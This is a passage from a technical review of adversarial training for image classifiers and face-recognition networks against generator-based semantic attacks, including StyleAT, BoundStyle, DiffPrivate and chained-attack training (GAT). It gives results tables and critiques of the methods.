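$$S(x)=\{\,g(z,x) : \|z\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

The radius $\varepsilon$ affects which corruptions the set contains as well as how strong they are. A radius of 5, for example, covers JPEG compression and motion blur but not fog or snow. The pair trained classifiers with a radius of 28 and tested them at smaller radii, including 3.9 and 10.2, the median and 75th percentile of the norms of the codes for real corruptions.

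| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | New corruptions | Worst case, radius 3.9 | Worst case, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Real corruptions | 90.6% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random draws from the generator | 94.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Worst case from the generator | 94.6% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |
| L∞ noise | 89.7% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |

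The search added about 3 points over random draws at the median radius and 12 at the larger radius. Random draws may work well here because even a typical draw visibly corrupts the image.

The generator-trained networks also did well on three corruptions that were absent from training, including a change in colour saturation. But these corruptions were fixed changes rather than attacks, so they are weak evidence of robustness to a held-out attack. The L∞-trained network was tested on corruptions, but the generator-trained networks were not tested against L∞ attacks.

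Clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points in this study, although on-manifold training usually raises it. The generator had learned to produce severely corrupted pictures, which are rare in the clean test set, so its edits did not add the kind of data that on-manifold training normally supplies. Whether clean accuracy rises seems to depend on how closely the generator's pictures resemble the clean ones.

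Wong and Kolter repeated the experiment with lighting, training models to label the material of each pixel in photographs of scenes under 25 light sources. At the largest radius, worst-case training scored 35.4%, compared with 27.1% for training on the real relit photographs. On ordinary relit photographs, worst-case training did worse, scoring 41.7% compared with 45.2%.

### An exception on LSUN

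Poursaeed and colleagues reported that training on generator edits alone gave classifiers considerable robustness to noise, which contradicts the second half of the rule. They edited StyleGAN pictures of the ten scene types in LSUN, a large photograph dataset. In bedroom pictures, StyleGAN's early layers control the viewpoint, the middle layers the furniture, and the last layers colours and materials. To get varied edits, they changed a few neighbouring layers at a time. Each step moved those layers' settings in the direction that pushed the classifier towards the class it had ranked least likely.

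The network's clean accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5% after training. The team then compared it with networks trained on the recolouring attack ReColorAdv, the spatial attack StAdv, and the perceptual attack that Laidlaw and colleagues used in their training.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | StyleGAN edits | PGD noise | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN edits | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
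| PGD noise | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| Spatial | 76.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% |
| Perceptual | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |

If these results hold up, StyleGAN training transfers better than any other method in the table. Against each held-out attack, the StyleGAN-trained network was at least 69% as accurate as the network trained on that attack. Transfer between noise and recolouring is again one-way, with 37.9% in one direction and 7.3% in the other.

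The score of 39.4% against PGD noise is far above the 0.3% that Lin and colleagues measured for latent training. Poursaeed and colleagues don't state the attack's limit or number of steps, so a weak attack might explain part of the gap. But it can't have been very weak, because it cut the spatially trained network's score to 3.1%.

The difference between the two teams' edits may matter more. Each layer of StyleGAN takes style settings and grids of random noise that determine details such as the exact position of hairs. Lin and colleagues changed only the style settings. Poursaeed and colleagues also changed the noise grids, the finest of which affect the picture almost pixel by pixel, so training on their edits could resemble training on Lp noise. Separate results for networks trained on style edits and on noise edits would test this explanation, but Poursaeed and colleagues did not report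 them. Testing with a stronger noise attack, such as AutoAttack, would also help to rule out gradient masking.

The gain of 0.6 points in clean accuracy is small, and the extra generated pictures might have produced it even without adversarial edits. Clean accuracy also rose by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on a face dataset, so the direction is at least consistent. Poursaeed and colleagues contrast this with training on a weak noise attack, which lowered clean accuracy on LSUN by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

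### Pixel training against coarse edits

Whether Lp training protects against generator edits depends on which features the edits change. Dunn and colleagues studied this by making small changes to BigGAN's activations as it generated an image. Changes in the early layers alter large features, such as an object's shape, while changes in the late layers alter edges and textures.

For each picture, the attack picked a wrong class at random and gradually relaxed the limit on the edit until the classifier predicted that class. The table gives the average size of the edit needed, so higher numbers mean greater robustness. Sizes are comparable only within a column.

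| ImageNet classifier | First six layers | Middle six layers | Last six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet, ordinary training | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Lp training made ResNet-50 much more robust to fine edits and much less robust to coarse ones. Edits to the generator's first six layers could be about a third as large and still fool the Lp-trained networks, compared with networks trained without it. Dunn and colleagues suggest that the Lp-trained networks have learned to ignore fine texture and so depend more on large features, which coarse edits change.

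The Lp-trained networks were also less accurate on clean ImageNet pictures, at 55% to 58% compared with 76% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the result, because the same networks needed larger edits in the middle and late layers. On handwritten digits, pixel training had no effect on robustness to coarse edits, perhaps because coarse and fine features differ less in such simple, low-resolution pictures.

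This pattern fits the results of Gowal and colleagues, who found that L∞ training helped a great deal against edits that change only the fine part of the code. It helped much less in the study by Lin and colleagues, where the edits could affect coarse and fine features together. The pattern also fits the earlier finding that L∞ training protects against small recolourings but not large hue shifts.

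### The cost of the search and diffusion models

In 2020, Wong and Kolter trained their CIFAR-10 generator in 22 hours and the classifier in another 28, using one consumer graphics card. This was possible because the images and the generator were small.

Larger generators need far more computation. Gowal and colleagues encode each face once before training the classifier, using 2,000 gradient steps per face. For 180,000 faces, that is 360 million steps, each with two forward passes through StyleGAN. AdvMix then takes about 35 search steps per picture in each epoch, five times as many as the standard L∞ recipe. Dunn and colleagues needed about a minute on a data-centre GPU to find one BigGAN edit. At that speed, one GPU would need about two and a half years to attack all 1.3 million ImageNet training pictures once.

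None of these designs uses a diffusion model, a generator that starts from noise and removes it over many steps. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, lists diffusion models alongside GANs and autoencoders as tools for making adversarial images. The diffusion-based attack in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) has a different purpose from training. A long search can be worthwhile for a single successful image, but training repeats the search for every image in every epoch.

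Suppose a diffusion model makes an image in 20 denoising steps and the attack takes seven gradient steps, as in the usual L∞ recipe. If the gradient passes through every denoising step, each training image needs 140 forward and 140 backward passes through the diffusion model, compared with seven of each for a GAN. One epoch on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would then need 7 million forward passes through the diffusion model, which is usually much larger than the classifier.

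Developers could reduce the computation by denoising in fewer steps or by sending the gradient through only the last few. Either change would weaken the search, so it might miss harmful edits. They could also make the edited pictures once in advance against a fixed classifier. That would take much less computation, but the pictures would not adapt as the classifier improved, which was also a weakness of the recolouring experiment by Chen and colleagues. Shapira and colleagues' 2026 training for face recognition still uses a GAN.

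## Training face recognition on GAN-edited faces

The speed of generator-based attacks also affected the design of StyleAT, the face-recognition defence that Shapira and colleagues published in September 2026. The strongest existing attack they knew of was Le and Carlsson's *DiffPrivate* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to alter a face until recognition software no longer matches it to the same person. DiffPrivate takes about 79 seconds per picture on a workstation graphics card, so one card would need 48 days to attack the 52,269 training faces once. Shapira and colleagues therefore built a faster attack, BoundStyle, from a GAN. They trained on BoundStyle and kept DiffPrivate as a held-out attack.

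### Matching two photographs

Face verification means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. That person may not appear in the training data, so there is no fixed list of classes. A network turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the face, and the program accepts the pair if the two embeddings are similar enough. With a stricter similarity threshold, the program accepts fewer pairs of different people but also rejects more genuine pairs.

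Shapira and colleagues set the similarity threshold so that the network wrongly accepts 1% of unedited pairs of different people as matches. The attacker edits one photograph in a genuine pair, which shows the same person twice, to push the similarity below the threshold, as someone might to avoid surveillance. Robust accuracy is the share of genuine pairs that the network still accepts after the edit.

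This measure leaves out the opposite error, accepting a stranger's face that has been edited to pass as someone else's. Training could make a network more tolerant of edited faces in general, including strangers', and these tests would not show it.

### From a photograph to a bounded edit

BoundStyle edits a photographed face by changing its latent code in the generator StyleGAN3. To find the code, it refines an encoder's estimate with 150 gradient steps. It then adjusts the generator itself for another 125 steps to make the face easier to edit without losing its identity. The reconstruction is almost exact, which avoids much of the error that hampered earlier latent-space training.

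Let $l$ be the code, $G$ the generator, $F$ the face network and $x_e$ the other photograph of the same person. The attack looks for a shift $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\beta}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(F(G(l+\delta)),\,F(x_e)\big),$$

where sim is usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It runs projected gradient descent from a random point in the ball, but divides the gradient by the size of its largest entry instead of keeping only the signs:

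$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\beta\left(\delta-\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_\infty}\right),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the similarity and $\Pi_\beta$ projects back into the ball. The number in the code with the largest gradient moves by $\alpha$. In these experiments $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, so most steps overshoot the ball and the projection puts the edit back on its surface. The attack therefore tends to use its full budget.

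The budget $\beta$ limits how far the code moves but not in which direction. To preserve identity, Perez (2023), in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, limited both, allowing only certain attributes to change, and by different amounts. Direction may matter more in StyleGAN3. Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues (2022), in *Third Time's the Charm?*, found its commonly used latent spaces more entangled than StyleGAN2's, so one direction tends to change several attributes together. Shapira and colleagues found that the main directions of BoundStyle's edits included ageing, younger skin and head pose, but also nose shape and face width, which help people tell faces apart.

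The full attack takes 30 steps and 8.3 seconds per picture, but training uses only three steps. At $\beta=3$, thirty steps cut an undefended network's accuracy from 99.1% to 39.5%, and three steps cut it to 51.2%, about four fifths of that drop.

### Three losses

Verification has no class scores, so StyleAT uses a triplet loss. It compares a photograph $a$ with another photograph $p$ of the same person and a photograph $n$ of someone else:

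$$\max\big\{0,\ \mathrm{sim}(F(n),F(a))-\mathrm{sim}(F(p),F(a))+\mu\big\}.$$

The loss is zero once the genuine pair is more similar than the mismatched pair by at least $\mu$. The program picks $n$ from the batch's images of other people, choosing the one whose embedding is closest to that of $a$.

StyleAT computes this loss in three ways. For the clean loss, $a$ is the original photograph. For the semantic loss, $a$ is a three-step BoundStyle edit of the photograph with $\beta=3$. For the pixel loss, $a$ is the edited face plus L∞ noise of up to 24 of 255 levels, computed with two steps of PGD. The training objective is a weighted average of the three losses. For a ResNet, the weights are 0.35 for clean, 0.45 for semantic and 0.2 for pixel. For RepVGG, another convolutional network, they are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

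The noise limit is three times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, found that L∞ training made no progress at a limit of 16 unless they raised the limit in stages. StyleAT may avoid this problem because it gives the pixel loss a small weight and computes it with a weak, two-step attack.

### White-box results

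Shapira and colleagues tested the networks on 216 genuine pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and 156 from VGG-Face, two standard collections of face photographs. They removed people who resembled anyone in the training data. The white-box attacker runs 30 steps of BoundStyle or 70 of DiffPrivate against the defended network itself. The numbers after the attack names are budgets and cannot be compared between the two attacks.

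| Test set and network | Training | Clean | BoundStyle 2 | BoundStyle 3 | DiffPrivate 4 | DiffPrivate 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, ResNet | Ordinary | 99.1% | 70.8% | 39.5% | 71.8% | 33.8% |
| LFW, ResNet | StyleAT | 99.5% | 84.3% | 50.7% | 86.6% | 47.2% |
| LFW, RepVGG | Ordinary | 99.1% | 69.4% | 40.5% | 72.7% | 38.0% |
| LFW, RepVGG | StyleAT | 99.5% | 84.7% | 54.3% | 92.6% | 50.0% |
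| VGG-Face, ResNet | Ordinary | 100.0% | 59.6% | 34.6% | 30.3% | 17.4% |
| VGG-Face, ResNet | StyleAT | 100.0% | 65.4% | 35.3% | 41.9% | 18.1% |
| VGG-Face, RepVGG | Ordinary | 100.0% | 60.3% | 32.0% | 32.3% | 17.4% |
| VGG-Face, RepVGG | StyleAT | 99.4% | 69.9% | 35.7% | 43.2% | 20.6% |

On LFW, StyleAT raised the ResNet's accuracy by 13.5 points against BoundStyle, the training attack, at budget 2, and by 13.4 points against DiffPrivate, the held-out attack, at budget 6. The 95% confidence intervals for the defended and undefended networks do not overlap at budgets of 1.5 and above for BoundStyle, or 4 and above for DiffPrivate.

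The results on VGG-Face are weaker. At the highest budgets, the ResNet gained 0.7 points against each attack, or one extra pair, and RepVGG gained 3.7 and 3.2 points. Against DiffPrivate at budget 4, both networks gained about 11 points, so some robustness carried over to this test set, but the confidence intervals overlap at every budget. Overlap alone does not rule out a real gain, since the networks faced the same pairs and StyleAT did better at every budget of both attacks. Shapira and colleagues also set the threshold on LFW, so the share of strangers who pass on VGG-Face may not be 1%.

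### When the attacker ignores the defence

The paper reports its largest gains on an easier test, in which the attacker edits faces to fool the original network and the defended network then receives the same pictures. StyleAT gained up to 33.3 points against BoundStyle and 50.9 against DiffPrivate in this test, compared with at most 20.9 in the white-box tests.

Without a defence, RepVGG's accuracy on LFW was 38.0% under DiffPrivate at budget 6. StyleAT raised it to 88.9% when the attacker ignored the defence and to 50.0% when the attacker targeted it, so about three quarters of the gain disappears when the defence is targeted.

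Some of the gain may have little to do with robustness, because DiffPrivate transfers poorly between networks. An undefended transformer network kept 49% accuracy when DiffPrivate attacked it directly, but 90% to 97% on faces edited to fool convolutional networks. Any change to a network's parameters could make an attack designed for the original network less effective, though a fine-tuned copy resembles the original more than a different architecture does.

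BoundStyle transfers much better, with accuracy on other networks typically within 5 to 15 points of the white-box figure. A gain of 33.3 points is therefore harder to explain by a change of parameters alone.

### Pixel noise inside a semantic attack

DiffPrivate has two versions, and Shapira and colleagues' description matches the one built on Stable Diffusion. This version compresses the photograph into a latent code, adds noise in a reversible way, and adjusts the model's empty text prompt so that denoising reproduces the face. It then optimises the noisy code to change the identity that a face network detects. A mask confines the changes to important parts of the face, and an extra loss preserves the picture's structure.

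Le and Carlsson wanted this version to produce imperceptible adversarial changes, so hidden noise was part of the design. Shapira and colleagues looked for such noise because training on it would teach a network to resist noise rather than changes to a face. They give four results to show that the two attacks differ, but the last concerns only BoundStyle.

- Six simple filters, including blurring and JPEG compression, raised accuracy by up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate but by at most 6 points against BoundStyle.
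- DiffPrivate's changes contain finer detail. More than 90% of the energy of BoundStyle's changes lies below a spatial frequency of about 15, compared with about 30 for DiffPrivate.
- Adding the pixel loss to training raised accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 points and changed accuracy against BoundStyle by only about one point in either direction.
- BoundStyle's main directions correspond to visible attributes such as age and pose.

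The filter test, which Bhattad and colleagues also used on their colour and texture attacks, does not conclusively show whether an attack relied on noise or on a visible edit. DiffPrivate stopped as soon as it fooled the target network, so many edited faces probably scored just below the match threshold. Any small change, such as filtering, could then restore the match in either case.

In Le and Carlsson's own tests, DiffPrivate still worked on 92% to 98% of one set of celebrity faces after the same six kinds of filter. Their attack could change an image by any amount. They also used a stricter threshold, which accepted only 0.1% of strangers as matches and so made genuine matches easier to break.

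The frequency test has a different weakness. It measures which frequencies contain most of the change, but not which part of the change fools the network. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) also warns that adversarial noise is not confined to high frequencies.

Better evidence comes from DiffPure, a defence that Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It mixes the attacked picture $x_a$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

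$$x(t)=\sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\,\epsilon,$$

and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Here $\alpha(t)$ falls as $t$ grows, so a larger $t$ means more noise. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked pictures move closer together as the noise increases. A moderate amount can therefore wash out small local changes, while too much also erases the content. A new head pose or an older face should survive.

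DiffPure raised accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 36.6 points and lowered it against BoundStyle by up to 6. In Le and Carlsson's tests, DiffPure cut DiffPrivate's success to 35%, whereas simple filters barely weakened the attack. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (Salar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in other diffusion-based attacks. These findings, the attack's stated aim and the effect of the pixel loss together make a good case that DiffPrivate relies partly on hidden noise.

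### How much of the transfer is semantic

If DiffPrivate is partly a noise attack, robustness to it may come from StyleAT's noise training. Shapira and colleagues retrained the ResNet without the pixel loss and repeated the white-box test on LFW.

| Attack and budget | Ordinary training | Clean and semantic losses | All three losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle 2 | 70.8% | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| BoundStyle 3 | 39.5% | 51.9% | 50.7% |
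| DiffPrivate 4 | 71.8% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| DiffPrivate 5 | 41.7% | 46.3% | 54.2% |
| DiffPrivate 6 | 33.8% | 38.0% | 47.2% |

The pixel loss made almost no difference against BoundStyle. Against DiffPrivate at budget 6, training without the pixel loss gained 4.2 points, or nine pairs, and adding it gained another twenty pairs, so more than two thirds of the improvement depended on noise training. At budget 4, about half did.

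The smaller gain at budget 6 may be chance, since 38.0% lies within the undefended network's confidence interval of 27.8% to 40.3%. At budget 4, the network trained without the pixel loss scored above the corresponding interval, so some robustness probably transfers from BoundStyle edits alone. This gain may not come entirely from the edits, however, because Shapira and colleagues did not fine-tune a network on the clean loss alone for comparison. The further gain from adding the pixel loss cannot be attributed entirely to noise resistance either, because that loss also uses faces that BoundStyle has already edited.

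A network trained only on pixel noise would help to separate the two effects. Shapira and colleagues point to DOA, which Wu and colleagues developed to defend against adversarial eyeglasses and stickers, as a stand-in. DOA trains on pictures with a small rectangle of strong adversarial noise and no semantic edits. The DOA-trained ResNet scored 54.6% on LFW against DiffPrivate at budget 5, about the same as StyleAT's 54.2%. It scored only 35.4% against BoundStyle at budget 3, which was below the undefended network's score.

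DOA's result supports the view that a defence can resist DiffPrivate without learning to handle changes in age or pose. It is weaker evidence about L∞ training, because DOA trains on noise in one rectangle and L∞ training uses faint noise over the whole picture. Wu and colleagues designed DOA because L∞ training had done poorly against eyeglass and sticker attacks.

### Human recognition and cost

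Shapira and colleagues showed 181 volunteers 30 pairs of faces each to check whether the edited faces still looked like the same person. People answered correctly on about 85% of unedited pairs. On genuine (same-person) pairs with a BoundStyle edit, accuracy fell to 64.8% at budget 1, 48.2% at budget 2 and 33.2% at budget 3. It was 47.0% for DiffPrivate at budget 6.

By this standard, many of the edits behind the largest white-box gains changed the person's apparent identity. Shapira and colleagues treat the highest budgets as stress tests. At a BoundStyle budget of 1, where most people still recognised the face, StyleAT raised the ResNet's accuracy from 93.5% to 97.7% on LFW and from 84.0% to 88.5% on VGG-Face.

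The same problem affects training, because StyleAT always trains at budget 3. Its three-step edits may be milder than the ones people judged, but they can move the code just as far. The network may therefore be learning to match faces that most people would call different. There is no sign of harm in clean accuracy, but only a test with edited faces of strangers could show whether the network now accepts too many of them as matches.

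StyleAT also takes a lot of compute. Finding the codes and tuning the generator took about nine GPU-days, though later training runs can reuse the results. Each run took up to four days on eight graphics cards, or about 32 GPU-days, and Shapira and colleagues needed several runs to choose the settings. Running every attack against one network took roughly another GPU-day, so they tested on only 372 pairs.

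## Training on chains and sequences of attacks

StyleAT's pixel loss adds L∞ noise to a face that BoundStyle has already edited, so each of these training pictures combines two attacks. Generalized adversarial training (GAT), which Hsiung and colleagues developed for image classifiers, applies six attacks to one picture: changes of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, a rotation, and L∞ noise. Continual robust training adds new attack families one at a time, as defenders learn of them. GAT and continual robust training both start from a network that already resists Lp noise, and both risk losing some of that robustness.

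### One gradient search per attack

Let $A_k(x;\delta_k)$ be attack $k$ with setting $\delta_k$, and let $\pi$ be the order in which the attacks run. The attacked picture is

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=A_{\pi(n)}\big(\cdots A_{\pi(2)}(A_{\pi(1)}(x))\cdots\big).$$

Each of the five semantic attacks has a single adjustable number, and all of them have fixed limits.

| Attack | What the setting does | Limits |
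|---|---|---|
| Hue | Turns every hue by the same angle | −180° to 180° |
| Saturation | Multiplies saturation | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | Adds to every channel, on a 0-to-1 scale | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast | Multiplies every channel | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | Rotates the picture about its centre | −10° to 10° |
| L∞ noise | Changes each channel of each pixel separately | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |

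For each attack in turn, the program draws a random setting from the permitted interval $[\alpha_k,\beta_k]$ and improves it by gradient steps:

$$\delta_k\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_{[\alpha_k,\beta_k]}\big(\delta_k+s_k\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta_k}L)\big),\qquad s_k=\frac{2.5\,(\beta_k-\alpha_k)}{2T}.$$

During training, each attack takes $T=7$ steps of equal length, about 3.6 degrees for rotation and 64 degrees for hue. The program then fixes the setting and passes the altered image to the next attack. A chain of six attacks therefore needs 42 gradient steps, six times as many as the standard L∞ recipe.

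Laidlaw and Feizi optimised all the settings of their combined attack together. When Hsiung and colleagues tried this with their own chain of five semantic attacks, it was much less effective. Against an L∞-trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the chain succeeded on 75.5% of correctly classified pictures when the attacks were optimised one after another, but on only 46.3% when they were optimised together. Hsiung and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of searching over more variables at once. This fits the failure of joint training in 2019, when the combined training attack was probably too weak.

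### Choosing the order

The order of the attacks matters because each one works on the output of the one before. On ImageNet, a contrast change followed by L∞ noise succeeded on 58.2% of the pictures that an L∞-trained network had classified correctly, compared with 48.8% when the noise came first. This is probably because the attack fits its noise to a particular picture, and changing the contrast afterwards makes that noise less effective.

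Six attacks can run in 720 orders, too many to try for every batch. Hsiung and colleagues search for a good one with a scheduling matrix $Z$, in which the entry $z_{ij}$ is the weight of attack $j$ at position $i$. Every row and every column adds up to 1. At each position, the program applies all the attacks separately and blends the results:

$$x^{i}=\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_{ij}\,A_j(x^{i-1};\delta_j),\qquad x^0=x.$$

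Because the final blend depends smoothly on $Z$, the program can compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to each weight in $Z$. It adds this gradient to $Z$, takes the exponential of every entry, and alternately rescales the rows and columns for 20 rounds to bring their sums close to 1. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard assignment method, then turns the weights into an order that uses each attack once.

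The blend only approximates a real chain. If rotation has a weight of one half at some position, the result resembles a double exposure of the rotated and unrotated pictures, which no real chain produces. Scheduling still raised the attack's success rate over random orders by an average of 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet.

GAT comes in two versions. GAT-f draws a random order for each batch, and GAT-fs uses the scheduled one.

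### Starting from an L∞-robust network

Hsiung and colleagues found that GAT was unstable when they trained a network from scratch, and they attributed this to the number of different attacks. They therefore fine-tuned a network that L∞ training had already made robust. In most of their comparisons, fine-tuning also gave higher clean accuracy than training from scratch.

The "f" in GAT-f stands for fine-tuning, which lasts 150 epochs on CIFAR-10. Training the ResNet-50 there took 16 hours on eight data-centre graphics cards with random orders and 28 hours with scheduled ones. ImageNet training took about three days on 64 cards, so the team used only random orders for it.

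The choice of loss also affects robustness. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 scored 66.0% against scheduled semantic chains when trained with the ordinary adversarial loss of Mądry and colleagues, but 40.4% with the TRADES loss. The paper uses the ordinary loss in its main experiments.

### Results on the trained attacks

The table compares ResNet-50 networks under scheduled chains. The "semantic chain" consists of the five attacks other than noise, and the full chain adds L∞ noise. The last column gives accuracy against L∞ noise alone, measured with AutoAttack.

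| Dataset and training | Clean | Semantic chain | Full chain | L∞ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ noise | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, GAT-f | 82.3% | 66.0% | 18.8% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-10, GAT-fs | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% | 41.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, L∞ noise | 62.4% | 9.0% | 2.8% | 28.9% |
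| ImageNet, GAT-f | 60.0% | 38.9% | 11.8% | 20.9% |

On CIFAR-10, GAT-f scored 45 points higher than L∞ training against the semantic chain and 15 points higher against the full chain, but its clean accuracy was 4.7 points lower. On both datasets, L∞ training alone produced less semantic robustness than ordinary training. Perceptual adversarial training, another baseline, did no better than L∞ training, scoring 17.5% against the semantic chain on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% against the full chain.

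GAT also lost L∞ robustness, although every training chain included L∞ noise. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues show in *Supplementary Material* that accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 10.5 points on CIFAR-10 for GAT-f and by 8 points on ImageNet, from 28.9% to 20.9%. Xie and colleagues attribute such losses in joint training to incompatible gradients.

The ImageNet network is still vulnerable to noise. Its accuracy was 51.0% against the hue attack alone and 38.9% against all five semantic attacks, but adding L∞ noise to the chain cut it to 11.8%.

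All these figures are for attacks used in training, with the same limits. They show that one network can resist many combinations of those attacks, but not that its robustness transfers to attacks left out of training.

Hsiung and colleagues also compared ten leading L∞ defences from RobustBench. The defences' ranking under AutoAttack correlated only weakly with their ranking under attack chains, at 0.36 to 0.38, and the paper concludes that L∞ tests alone give an incomplete picture of robustness. But the rankings under random and scheduled chains correlated even less with each other, at 0.16. With only ten models, these correlations are too noisy to be strong evidence.

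### Equal accuracy with different failure rates

On ImageNet, the hue attack succeeded on 34.3% of the images that the ordinary ResNet-50 had classified correctly, but on only 17.7% of those that GAT-f had classified correctly. The two networks still had nearly the same accuracy under the attack, 50.9% for the ResNet-50 and 51.0% for GAT-f, because GAT-f had lower accuracy on clean images.

| Out of 100 pictures | Ordinary network | GAT-f |
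|---|---|---|
| Correct when unaltered | 76.1 | 60.0 |
| Lost to the hue attack | 26.1 | 10.6 |
| Still correct | 50.0 | 49.4 |
| Wrong when unaltered, correct after the attack | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Correct under attack | 50.9 | 51.0 |

GAT roughly halved the failure rate, which measures how often a hue change overturns a correct answer. But the two networks had equal robust accuracy, the share of all pictures classified correctly under attack. Without an attack, the ordinary network's accuracy was 16.1 percentage points higher, so a user worried only about hue shifts would have no reason to prefer GAT. The initial L∞ training accounts for 13.7 of those points.

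The same effect appears on CIFAR-10 when GAT-f is compared with an L∞-trained network. GAT-f had a lower failure rate under every semantic attack applied alone. But its accuracy was lower under saturation changes (80.8% against 84.8%) and rotation (78.3% against 79.5%), because it classified fewer unattacked images correctly.

The hue attack in these tests may also have been weak. It caused the ordinary ResNet-50 to misclassify 14.4% of the CIFAR-10 images that the network had classified correctly. A single random hue shift had about the same success rate against the VGG16 that Hosseini and Poovendran tested, though the comparison is rough because the networks differ. The attack takes ten long steps, so it can try only a few angles, and clipping stops it at 180 degrees instead of letting it continue round the colour wheel. Trying all 360 whole degrees would show how many harmful hues it missed.

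On ImageNet, changing the hue may also make some labels wrong, because GAT allows any hue and the thousand classes include both lemons and oranges. This could be one reason hue still caused many more failures on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where the failure rate for GAT-f was 1.6%.

### Random changes in place of optimised ones

To test whether the search matters, Hsiung and colleagues applied random semantic changes in random order to the CIFAR-10 training set. They did this once, before training, then ran ordinary adversarial training on the changed images, using WideResNet-34s with three different starting points.

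| Training | Clean | Semantic chain | Full chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ training with TRADES, no semantic changes | 84.9% | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| Random changes, from scratch | 84.9% | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| Random changes, from an ordinary network | 88.1% | 28.5% | 3.9% |
| Random changes, from the TRADES network | 85.4% | 47.5% | 9.8% |
| GAT-f | 83.4% | 67.8% | 20.1% |
| GAT-fs | 83.2% | 66.7% | 21.9% |

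Training on optimised changes gave 20 points more accuracy than training on random ones against the semantic chain, and 10 more against the full chain. Random changes alone raised the TRADES network's accuracy against the semantic chain from 8.1% to 47.5%, about two thirds of the way to GAT-f. With the same randomly changed images, starting from the L∞-robust network rather than an ordinary one added 19 points, almost as much as optimising the changes.

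Hsiung and colleagues conclude that the gradient search and the order scheduling are both essential, but their table supports the first claim better than the second. GAT-f, which uses random orders, did slightly better against the semantic chain than GAT-fs, which uses scheduling. Scheduling helped only when the chain contained noise, and then by at most 3.3 points on this network.

The benefit of the search is uncertain, because GAT and the training on random changes also differed in other ways. The randomly changed pictures stayed the same in every epoch, while GAT makes new pictures for each batch. The loss may also have differed, since the paper cites TRADES for its method of training on the random pictures. With the TRADES loss, GAT scored 34.0% against the semantic chain, compared with 47.5% for the same architecture trained on random changes. A fair test would draw new random changes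 for every batch and use the same loss for both.

### Tests of GAT by other researchers

Tests by other researchers have mostly used stronger versions of the attacks GAT trains on. *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the five semantic attacks but lets a chain use the same one more than once. If a chain rotates the picture twice, each rotation can be at most 5 degrees, so the total stays within the original limit of 10.

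Sun and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to search for chains of up to eight attacks that fooled an undefended VGG19 while changing the picture little. The best chain for ImageNet changed brightness, contrast, rotation, hue, saturation, brightness, rotation and saturation, in that order. They then tested the chains on defended networks. GAT was the most effective of the five defences they compared on ImageNet, but its robustness fell the most under the longer chain, whose success rate was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than that of the original five-attack chain. On CIFAR-10 the increase was 5 to 10 points.

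The longer chain took less time overall than the original, with one gradient step per attack instead of two. Sun and colleagues suggest that repeating an attack helps because each repetition starts from a new random setting, so the search is less likely to get stuck. If so, GAT's published scores partly reflect an incomplete search. They also acknowledge that repeated changes may slightly exceed the original limits. For example, two saturation changes of up to 1.15 each can multiply to 1.32, just above the permitted 1.3.

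刘, 杨 and colleagues (2025) object in *元微调对抗训练* ("meta-fine-tuning" adversarial training) that GAT trades protection against single attacks for protection against combined ones. The AutoAttack results support this for L∞ noise. They instead fine-tune one branch on diffusion-generated images to preserve L∞ robustness, and train a second branch on attack chains.

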